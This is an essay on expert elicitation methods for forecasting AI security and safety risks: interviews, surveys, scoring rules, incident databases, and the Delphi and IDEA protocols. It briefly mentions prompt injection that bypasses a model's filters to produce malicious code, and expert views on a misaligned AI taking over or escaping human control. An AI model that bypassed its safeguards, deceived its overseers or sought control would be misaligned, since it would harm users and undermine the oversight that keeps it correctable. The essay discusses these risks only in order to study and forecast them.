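# Expert elicitation across stakeholder groups for anticipating AI security and safety developments

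## What is expert elicitation, and why use it for AI security and safety?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining and recording experts' judgements about something uncertain. Governments and companies use it when they must decide before they have the data that would settle the question. It originated in systems theory and decision analysis in the mid-twentieth century, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the nuclear power industry have since used it. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes the result as a temporary summary of limited knowledge that can serve policy until better research is available.

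Expert elicitation differs from asking around because it is planned. The organizers decide in advance who counts as an expert, ask all of them the same questions, and record their answers and reasons. Beyond that, usage varies. The statistician O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, uses the term to mean expressing what experts know as probability distributions. Knol and colleagues also apply it to definitions, assumptions and models of cause and effect. Jessica (2022), in *Elicitation from different perspectives*, notes that human-computer interaction researchers use it even for beliefs that no fact could confirm. Work on AI requires the wider sense because its practitioners still disagree about what to count.

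### Themes, rankings and probabilities

An elicitation can end in themes, in a ranking or in probabilities, and it matters a good deal which.

For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people from government safety institutes, civil society, industry and universities, who repeatedly raised the need to know which AI harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. Interviews are a good way to find concerns that the interviewer had not thought of, but they produce themes like this one rather than predictions that could turn out wrong.

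Rankings of concerns are less reliable than they look. Knol and colleagues describe a study of genetically modified crops in which experts ranked the same list of uncertainties using two methods. They rated each uncertainty between 0 and 1 for its effect on the conclusion of a risk assessment, then allocated poker chips to show how much they would pay to eliminate it. The two rankings should have roughly agreed, but they did not agree very well. The experts may have misread the task or had different motives in mind each time. A ranking mixes what a person believes about the world with what that person cares about, so no later event can show that someone was wrong to rank the theft of AI models above disinformation.

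Eliciting probabilities and numerical ranges from experts can take a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used two rounds of a structured procedure called the IDEA protocol to ask nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers. For every quantity, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a rationale. A single model of ransomware attacks had ten such quantities, each at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give fifty sets of answers, which took weeks or months of part-time work.

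That labour produces a result that someone can check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove false, while a forecast of ten times the damage can be compared with the next year's losses. Checking a forecast requires a resolvable question, one with a date and a test that will show whether the event happened. Most of those fifty answers concern steps inside an attack that outsiders seldom observe, so the overall estimate will be easier to check than the individual answers.

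### How a probability earns a score

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question always earns 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

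One question shows very little about a forecaster, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five. With many questions, researchers can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% a hundred times sees about eighty of those events happen, and her average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, where lower is better. If she had said 95% each time, she would have been on the right side of 50% just as often, but her score would have been about 0.18. The extra confidence raises her score on the twenty misses by more than it lowers it on the eighty hits.

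Experts often make that mistake. O'Hagan reports studies in which people gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true value, and as few as 65% of the ranges did. He is cautious about the reasons, since researchers may, for instance, have picked quantities with surprising values, which would make the experts look worse than they are.

Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half the events on a list happen, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalises this. That person scores 0.25, while someone who correctly sorts the list into events with an 80% chance and events with a 20% chance scores 0.16.

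The score is least informative for rare disasters, where AI safety most needs it. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance of some disaster at 2% and 0.1%, a twentyfold disagreement. After a year without the disaster, they score 0.0004 and 0.000001, a difference too small to notice in the average of any ordinary set of questions. Scores can help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones on events that happen fairly often, but they provide almost no evidence about who is right on a rare event until one happens.

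### AI security and AI safety

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. AI safety means preventing harm that comes from a system's own behaviour or failure. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent. Their example of a security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions that bypass its filters and make it write malicious code. A safety problem can occur without an attacker, as when a model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data and a patient acts on it.

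Many cases involve both security and safety. If someone hijacks a self-driving car and crashes it, for example, a security breach causes a safety failure. Not everyone defines the terms this way, either. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 International AI Safety Report classifies malicious use as a safety issue. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) separates attacks on AI systems, deliberate misuse and accidents, but counts misuse as a security incident when a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. Under that rule, using a model to write a fraudulent email is a security incident if the user bypassed the model's guardrails, but only misuse if the model had none.

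Leaving these distinctions unclear can ruin an elicitation. If you ask ten people for the chance of "a serious AI safety incident" next year, some will include cyberattacks and others won't, so their numbers will differ even if they agree about every fact.

### Why not just count what has happened?

A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. Forecasters take the outside view when they judge a case by how similar cases turned out, and the inside view when they judge it by its own details. A hospital that wants to know whether someone will attack its diagnostic AI next year could take the outside view and ask what share of similar hospitals suffered such an attack last year. If good records existed, this base rate would be the obvious place to start, and there would be less need for experts.

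Records of AI incidents are growing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms maintained by volunteers and editors, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Such reports help explain how things go wrong. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses reports from the database to identify six mechanisms by which AI use leads to harm. The reports are less useful for estimating how often harms occur.

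Mengesha and colleagues explain that an incident count is the product of how much people use AI systems, how often each use does harm, and what share of that harm people report. If use doubles and the press reports three times as large a share of cases, the count rises sixfold even though each use is as dangerous as before.

Their own test case shows how serious this problem can be. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found twelve: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which relied on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Measured by entries, harm grew sixfold, but they estimated that the number of conversations behind the entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

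Better laws will not fix this soon. The EU's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to authorities, but nobody has to pool or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only the most serious events at a few leading developers. Databases built from news stories over-represent dramatic events covered in English and miss slow, diffuse harm. McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, attributes companies' silence to product liability, because the data that would make a product safer are also evidence against its maker.

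The AI Security Likelihood Project is the most direct attempt to forecast from such records. Harriet Farlow, who heads the Australian firm Mileva Security Labs, led it with the researcher Tania Sadhani. Researchers had studied the severity of attacks on AI far more than their likelihood, and the Foresight Institute gave USD 50,000 towards closing that gap, according to MINT's *AI Security Likelihood Analysis*. In *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*, Farlow and Sadhani asked whether such attacks were happening outside the laboratory and what past attacks could teach about future ones. The team found 91 AI security incidents in the incident databases, added detail to each and fitted several statistical models, according to *Harriet Farlow*, Black Hat MEA's conference page about her talk on the results.

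Ninety-one cases are enough to answer yes to the first of those questions. They show methods that attackers have used, such as hiding malicious code inside freely downloadable AI models. They also show that the true number of cases is at least 91. They can support a rough rate of *recorded* incidents, because if the incidents were independent, chance alone would move a count of 91 only between about 72 and 110.

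That range is misleadingly narrow because it accounts only for chance, which is a smaller problem than unrecorded attacks. If half of all attacks reach a database, the true number is about 182, but if only one in fifty does, it is about 4,550. We cannot tell from the 91 cases which is right. We also don't know how many systems were exposed, so we cannot calculate our hospital's odds of being attacked. If we divide the cases among ten kinds of attack, each kind has about nine. There are no cases of attacks that no one has tried yet, and new AI systems keep making new kinds possible. Sadhani's later talk, announced in Meetup's *Can open-source data improve how we estimate AI Security Incident likelihood?*, treats likelihood as a guide to how much an organisation should spend on security or insurance. The main obstacle to using it that way is not knowing how many systems were exposed. The project's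 boldest claim, that cyber security will soon be a branch of AI security, is an expert judgement that could not be calculated from 91 cases.

Analysts rely on judgement whether or not they plan to, and elicitation at least records whose judgement it was. Mengesha and colleagues rank elicitation below direct measurement and below estimates assembled from partial sources. They also say that the analyst should report that no estimate is possible if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or if the experts cannot agree. I think this rule deserves wider use.

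### Why one group is not enough

What people can judge depends largely on what they see in their work. Developers see a system's abilities and its failures in testing before release, often months before anyone else. They see less of what happens after release, and they have a stake in the answer. Knol and colleagues call the resulting distortion motivational bias, and suggest asking for a careful argument behind each judgement as a partial remedy.

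Security practitioners know what attackers do, which is often simpler and more mundane than what researchers imagine. They are trained to look for adversaries, so they can miss harm that doesn't involve one. Farlow argued in a talk that AI security, not AI safety, should be security professionals' main concern. That may be sound advice for them, but a panel made up only of people who followed it would be poor at anticipating harms such as a patient receiving wrong medical advice.

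Officials know what the law allows and what their own agencies have deployed, and some receive incident reports that the public never sees. Few can inspect a model themselves. They are also hard to recruit. In the study of genetically modified crops, regulators were too busy to take part and felt uneasy about criticising another agency's risk assessment. Civil society groups hear from people affected by AI, including those whose slow or scattered harms never make the news. These groups rarely have access to a company's internal tests, and the cases they hear about are not a representative sample.

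Generalist forecasters work in none of these places, but they are practiced at starting from base rates and turning mixed evidence into probabilities. The best of them, known as superforecasters, earned the name by forecasting earlier questions accurately. However, generalists depend on what specialists publish and may not notice when a technical change has made the old base rate useless.

Few people have the expertise of several stakeholder groups. Murray and colleagues report a shortage of experts who know both AI and the specific danger being studied. One solution is to give each group the part of the question it can answer. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of health spending, collected judgements first from clinical experts in each disease area, then from policy experts who had considered the clinicians' answers.

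Insiders do not always welcome such an arrangement. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* describes a Belgian project on where to study pollution in people's bodies. The organisers planned to have outside scientists, policy experts and social scientists each assess the aspects within their own field. After intense debate, they made an exception and let natural scientists at their own research centre judge the public health and research questions. Those scientists had insisted on this, arguing that they already had the expertise and that it would be more practical.

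## How are the groups chosen and the questions asked?

A study across stakeholder groups needs a rule for who belongs to which group, because people can hold two roles at once or move between them. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts. One was both an engineer at Google DeepMind and a doctoral student in London, and another gave his interview before he joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute. A rule such as "main employer on the day of the interview" would settle both cases. Organisers should fix the rule before they collect answers, because afterwards they could move people between groups until the groups seemed to disagree.

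Organisers also have to decide whom to ask within a group. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) studied informal use of AI at work, outside the organisation's controls, through interviews with senior leaders in government and industry. Leaders are a sensible choice because they see how such use affects security and incident response, but they may be slow to learn about tools that their staff use without telling them.

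### Finding people to ask

Organisers ideally start with a list of everyone in the group, so that they can invite them all or draw names at random. Few groups have such a list, but AI researchers have something close to one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked.

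A list like that leaves out anyone who builds AI systems without publishing, including many people at companies. It also misses most security practitioners, officials and campaigners. No comparable list exists for these groups, so organisers turn to people they know. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), researchers at the security company Irregular and the think tank RAND used professional networks and approached organisations active in the field. They invited 30 experts to a first round of interviews, and five took part.

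Snowball recruitment extends such networks by asking each participant to suggest other people, then asking those people for suggestions too. It can reach experts who appear on no list, and a busy official who would ignore a stranger may respond to an introduction from a colleague. But it favours well-connected people. An expert whom forty colleagues might name is much more likely to enter the study than one whom two might name, regardless of their expertise. People also tend to suggest those they agree with, so a chain of referrals that starts in one circle can stay there. Organisers can reduce both problems by starting chains in several unconnected circles and limiting how many names they take from each person.

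A study that recruits from a list can still end up with some snowball sampling. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited researchers whose publications matched the survey's topics, then consulted specialists to find leading figures in smaller areas. They suspect that some recipients also forwarded the survey to people outside the invited group, but they could not check because the responses were anonymous.

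### The people who don't answer

Non-response causes bias when the people who decline hold different views from those who accept. In the AI Impacts survey, 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses. Of them, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. With a sample that large, chance alone would move the figure by only about two percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for non-response bias.

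The 85% who didn't answer could shift the 38% figure much further. If none of them shared that view, the true figure for the whole list would be about 6%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but anyone who quotes 38% as the opinion of the field is assuming that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. A larger sample with the same response rate would not make that assumption safer.

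Grace and colleagues tried to limit bias in who responded to their survey. They kept their invitations vague about the topic so that strong feelings about AI risk would give people less reason to respond. They offered a $50 reward to a small pilot group, got substantially more responses than from an unpaid group, and then offered it to everyone. Most kinds of researcher responded at similar rates. Only about one in ten respondents reported having thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, which is reassuring because people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. The views of the majority who didn't respond are still unknown, but a large distortion is less likely given these steps and results.

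O'Brien and colleagues had less protection against nonresponse bias. They invited 515 researchers without offering payment, and 53 (about 10%) responded. They advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

### The semi-structured interview

McLean conducted semi-structured interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, with a fixed list of questions and the freedom to follow up on answers. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like and when it would arrive, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Most interviewees understood an existential catastrophe to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He also asked people to answer from their own model of the world instead of deferring to others. This is good practice because people who repeat a respected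 colleague's opinion don't add an independent one.

The interview format suits a field that hasn't settled its terms. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that could do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Interviewees often told him that this was a poor definition and answered a different question they preferred. A survey form would have hidden this disagreement by forcing everyone to answer the question as written. He could also press people who were vague, and often had to beg for at least a plausible-sounding story. The drawback was that his interviewees answered subtly different questions, and the differences grew because he revised the list as he went.

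*Big Picture AI Safety* lists 17 participants, five of whom worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. The rest included academics in machine learning and law, staff of research non-profits, a grantmaker and a leader of the campaign to pause AI development. Their answers reflect opinion in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of that time with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Seven found it at least somewhat plausible that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its operators', would take over, and two rejected that scenario. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract argument, and eight thought it was too insular. McLean found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected.

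These counts don't support percentages, partly because McLean did not cover every topic in every interview. The seven people who accepted the AI takeover story are 41% of the 17 interviewed, but 78% of the nine who took a clear position on it. Even if all 17 had answered the same question and McLean had drawn them at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

He chose interviewees for variety of opinion and background, seniority, and ease of access, rather than at random. Seeking variety helps reveal which views exist, but it over-represents rare ones. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. He also approached staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential AI safety organisation, but none were available, so no one from MIRI could answer the criticisms that several interviewees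 made of it. FAR AI, the non-profit that funded the study, supplied two of the 17 interviewees, including its chief executive.

One reader of *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that the sample leaned towards the leading AI companies, Open Philanthropy (a major funder of AI safety work) and Open Philanthropy's grantees. Another replied that a "representative" sample could mean either an even draw from everyone who has ever worked on AI safety or a sample weighted by influence, and that the two would give different results. The second reader is right, and the same problem arises with other stakeholder groups. To measure what share of civil society holds a view, organisers must first decide whether a large charity counts for more than a volunteer group.

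### Names, recordings and candour

McLean quoted most people by name, so readers can tell who made each argument. But people who speak on the record may be more careful, especially about their employers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems slipping out of human control, drew on 14 interviews held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The researchers considered the rule essential because their interviewees ranged from technology companies to human rights investigators, and many would not normally share their analysis with one another.

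*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists its participants' roles and types of employer but not their names. Readers can see that the participants include eleven current or former research scientists at frontier AI companies, and judge the answers accordingly.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* recorded its interviews, had them professionally transcribed and then removed details that could identify people or organisations. *AI Security Priorities*, by Irregular and RAND, made no recordings and relied on structured notes. The lack of recordings may have put officials at ease, but it also means nobody can check whether the notes captured what they meant.

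### From transcripts to themes

Researchers usually analyse interviews by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. If someone says that agents will be the next big security problem, one researcher might label the passage "agents" and another "future attacks". A codebook, which lists the labels with their definitions, helps researchers label passages consistently.

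For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the first author drafted a codebook from the research questions. Two colleagues then coded independently and helped refine the codebook, and the whole team agreed on the final themes. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes a lighter procedure, in which one author created the codes, discussed them regularly with a senior colleague and then grouped them partly by how often they appeared. Independent coding makes it easier to notice when a theme comes from one researcher's way of reading the material.

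Some researchers object to treating agreement between coders as the goal, and they have a point, because two coders can agree perfectly on a shallow label. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* treated coding as interpretation, and used meetings to compare readings rather than to maximise agreement. But when a theme will later become a forecasting question, someone outside the research team should be able to see which passages it came from. The process can be loose. McLean says he drew one chart, of how many major breakthroughs people expected before human-level AI, partly by inferring their answers from "the vibe of the conversation".

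How often a theme comes up is a poor guide to its importance at this stage. A theme may come up often because the interviewer kept asking about it, and another may come up only once because only one official has seen the confidential incident behind it.

### When to stop interviewing

Researchers usually interview people until they reach saturation, the point at which new interviews add little or nothing new. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, the sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for building theories from interviews. Other researchers later adopted it for interview studies of all kinds.

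Nobody has found a number of interviews that is enough for every study. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reviews several attempts to find one. In one set of 60 interviews with fairly similar people, no new themes appeared after the twelfth. Another team reached saturation at the seventeenth interview, and a study across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, also report no agreement on a minimum. One practical rule is to analyse an initial batch of, for example, ten interviews and then continue until three in a row produce no new idea.

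This rule can stop a study too early. Suppose one person in ten in a group knows about some danger and would mention it if interviewed. The chance that none of twelve randomly chosen people know about it is 0.9^12, or about 28%. Three interviews in a row would miss it 73% of the time. The risk is greater with snowball recruitment, because friends of friends often know the same things. They soon repeat one another, and the researcher concludes that there is nothing more to learn.

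A study across groups therefore has to check for saturation within each group. After twelve interviews with developers, researchers may hear nothing new from that group but have barely started on civil society. If they stop there, later surveys and forecasts will omit the themes they didn't hear. The Irregular and RAND team's five interviews fed into a preliminary list of 60 possible AI security projects. That is a reasonable use of five interviews if later participants can add to the list. O'Brien and colleagues consulted about 15 experts on their own list, and their survey respondents still suggested 16 research directions that weren't on it.

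### What the IAPS survey measured

O'Brien and colleagues ran that survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. To find out which technical research most deserved funding, they divided the field into 105 research directions and asked people to rate those they knew about.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each direction on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the direction's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the average importance rating by the average tractability rating to get a "promise"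 score, with a maximum of 25.

| Research direction | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
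| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The first five rows are the top of the ranking. The last row is work that experts consider vital but too large for $10 million, so multiplication gives it a low rank. Several other kinds of practical security work ranked low for the same reason, including protecting the software supply chain and the files that contain a trained model. A funder with more money could reasonably put them near the top.

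The exact order is not very reliable. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked direction, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth place. The broader pattern is more reliable, since testing and monitoring fill most of the top places and theoretical work ranks near the bottom. Agent oversight's high position is also more convincing than most because nine people rated it.

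Even the broad pattern may partly reflect who answered. The researchers recruited people through their publications on these directions and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. Most people who choose to work on a problem think it is important and solvable, so it isn't surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents considered at least one direction to be both. Of the 43 who described their background, only one worked mainly for government. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a later survey ask respondents which directions they work on, so that their ratings can be compared with those of outsiders.

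### Why a priority is not a forecast

Like other rankings, these scores mix beliefs with values, so they are not probabilities that something will happen. Someone might be sure that criminals will exploit AI agents next year and still give research on agents a low rating because they think companies will fund it anyway.

The tractability statement comes closest to a prediction. It specifies a sum of money and a period of two years, but it can be tested only if somebody spends the money and people agree on what counts as significant progress.

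Ratings of concern have the same weakness. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of the respondents who answered the question thought that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues note that such a scenario may worry people because it seems especially disastrous or especially likely, and that they can't tell which from their results. To find out, they would have had to ask about likelihood and severity separately.

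### How wording moves the answers

Asking for a date or a probability avoids that confusion, but the wording can still change the answer greatly. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption.

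For each question, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average forecast for the question about all tasks reached a 50% chance in 2047. The forecast for the question about all occupations reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. The 10% dates were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

Since an occupation seems to consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, but they offer some possibilities:

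- Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they appear.
- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go.

The last explanation is plausible because anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate has a reason to give a late date. The assumption about disruption could also contribute to the gap, though it seems unlikely to explain all 69 years by itself. The two questions differed in several ways at once, so the survey cannot separate these causes. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the gap is not a one-year anomaly.

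Another comparison in the same survey was a randomized experiment. Grace and colleagues gave a random half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. They gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years, and asked for the chance by then. On the question about every task, the fixed-probability group put a 50% chance at 17 years, and the fixed-period group put it at 34. Only the format differed, so it must have caused the gap.

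The 17-year gap between formats makes it hard to plan around a date, since it is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement may well be real, though, because the researchers used both formats in both years. Even the format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast did in 2022. Repeating the same wording over time can reveal a change of opinion even when the dates themselves are unreliable.

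Testing questions on a few people in advance catches some problems, and Grace and colleagues did this for their new questions. They still had to discard answers from 206 people who said a milestone was less likely to be reached by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

### From a remark to a resolvable question

Even a clear question cannot be resolved unless it asks about something people will be able to observe. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year if it chose to. That definition usefully separates technical progress from business decisions, but if no laboratory tries, nobody can be sure whether it would have succeeded.

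Suppose an interviewee says, "Agents will be the next big security problem." Many experts would agree, and the remark fits the high rating for agent oversight in the IAPS survey. It still can't turn out wrong, because it has no date, no threshold and no source that would decide it. One possible replacement is this:

> Of the AI security incidents that happen in 2027 and appear in the AI Incident Database by 30 June 2028, will more than half involve an AI agent as the attacker's tool or target?

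Every part of the question required a choice, and each choice leaves something out.

| Words in the remark | What the question uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Agents" | AI systems that carry out tasks of several steps without a person approving each step | Assistants that ask for approval from users who click "yes" without reading |
| "Next" | Incidents during 2027 | A wave of attacks in 2028 |
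| "Big" | More than half of the listed incidents | Severity, since an attack that closes a hospital counts the same as one stolen password |
| "Security problem" | Someone deliberately attacks an agent or attacks with one | An agent that deletes a company's records by mistake |

The question is about the share of reported AI incidents that involve agents, because counts rise with press attention. The share is more reliable as long as reporting of agent incidents and other incidents grows at about the same pace. If reporters find agents more interesting than other AI systems, the share will exaggerate the problem too.

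Informed people should disagree about whether the threshold will be reached. A single incident would be too easy, and the IAPS survey's severe-harm line of 100 deaths or $10 billion would probably be too hard, since we can learn little from scoring forecasts of rare disasters. Setting the threshold at half is only a first guess, and organisers could try it on a few forecasters and adjust it.

The question has to come with rules. Two people should classify each incident independently, without knowing the forecasts, and a third should settle disagreements. Organisers should also cancel the question if the database lists fewer than, say, twenty security incidents for the year. That could happen, since Farlow and Sadhani's team found only 91 across the incident databases.

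Turning the interviewee's remark into a forecasting question loses her reasons. She may have meant that agents hold passwords and read untrusted messages, which gives attackers a way in. Under the final question, she would count as right if agents dominated the news for some unrelated reason, and as wrong if companies took her warning seriously and protected their agents. Organisers should record her reasons next to the question and ask her whether it captures what she meant. If she says no, they can learn more about what she meant before asking anyone for a probability.

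Writing several questions for one remark also helps. Researchers could ask whether an attack through an agent will cost a named company more than $100 million by a certain date, and whether insurers will exclude such attacks from standard policies. Each question covers something that the share of incidents does not measure. Conditional trees offer a more systematic way to choose questions, by organising them according to how much an early answer would change a later forecast.

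## How are many judgements combined into one estimate?

Experts who answer the same resolvable question rarely give the same number. Organisers can let them learn from one another and revise their estimates, and can combine the estimates with a formula. Many studies do both, and each step can add information or hide disagreement.

### The Delphi method

In 1944, General Henry Arnold ordered a report on technology the US military might use in future. Theory and trend lines turned out to be little help in areas without established scientific laws, so Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War at Project RAND, a research programme for the air force. They asked experts how likely, frequent and intense enemy attacks might be, let other experts comment anonymously, and repeated the process.

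In a classic Delphi study, each expert answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. This repeats until the experts agree, stop changing their answers, or complete a number of rounds fixed in advance.

Anonymity lets a junior analyst contradict a famous professor and the professor change his mind without embarrassment. The summary shares with the whole group evidence that only one or two people had. But people may also move towards the middle just because it is the middle. If five experts start between 1% and 40% and all settle on 5%, they look much more certain than before, even if nobody has learned anything.

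Delphi's record on accuracy is mixed. Basu and Schroeder reported in 1977 that a Delphi panel predicted a new product's sales over two years to within 3–4%, while quantitative methods missed by 10–15% and unstructured forecasts by about 20%. But that result covers only one product, and other Delphi studies have done poorly. Some defenders blame the way organisers ran those studies, but this explanation is hard to assess unless someone judges the procedure before the outcome is known. If the panellists are misinformed, Delphi may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

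The Delphi method suits studies with several stakeholder groups, because organisers can run a panel for each group and pass arguments between them. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean used a five-round Delphi to set priorities for digital development. It drew 1,454 contributions, and officials, academics, businesses and civil society all took part. Recent Delphi studies also put more weight on recording minority views than on reaching agreement, which helps when only one panellist knows about a confidential incident.

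### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that does not aim for consensus. Experts first study the evidence and make private estimates. They then compare answers, mainly to check whether they understood the question the same way and to test one another's reasons. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula.

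For each quantity, experts answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first encourages people to think of reasons why the answer might be low or high before they commit to a number. The last question lets them choose their own confidence level, because people asked for a 95% range usually make it too narrow. For example, an expert might say that between 10% and 40% of attacks will succeed, with a best guess of 20%, and be 70% confident in that range, meaning she sees a 30% chance that the true figure lies outside it.

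Another expert might give the same range with 90% confidence, so the organisers have to put the answers on a common scale. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, do this by fitting a curve to each expert's answers. They also give the experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion.

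SaferAI first ran a small pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It asked experts about one step in an attack on a large US company, in which a criminal group has already deceived an employee with a targeted email and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success at 25% without help from a language model.

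The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and 5.5 hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI could reliably solve. They had 7.5 minutes to read and estimate, 5 to discuss, and 2.5 to revise.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of those could not attend and two more left halfway through. The researchers excluded two of the remaining seven for misreading the question. The experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%, though the estimates for those tasks came from only five people.

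Discussion seems to have fixed at least one problem. On the easiest task, one expert's first answer was 75%, while everyone else's was between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, that expert's answer was 30%.

It may also have created a problem. The researchers had divided the experts into two groups, A and B, and had mixed employers within each. On the second-hardest task, these were their answers:

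| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could do such hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B argued that making real malware is messy and that success at isolated exercises shows little about it. Members of each group came to agree more with one another and less with the other group. Five people are too few to prove that the discussion caused this, but the result shows why organisers should be wary of agreement among people who have just talked to one another. The organisers could have shown each group the other's arguments and asked for a third estimate.

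### Should better experts count for more?

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by how well they do on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Researchers have used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the volcano on Montserrat.

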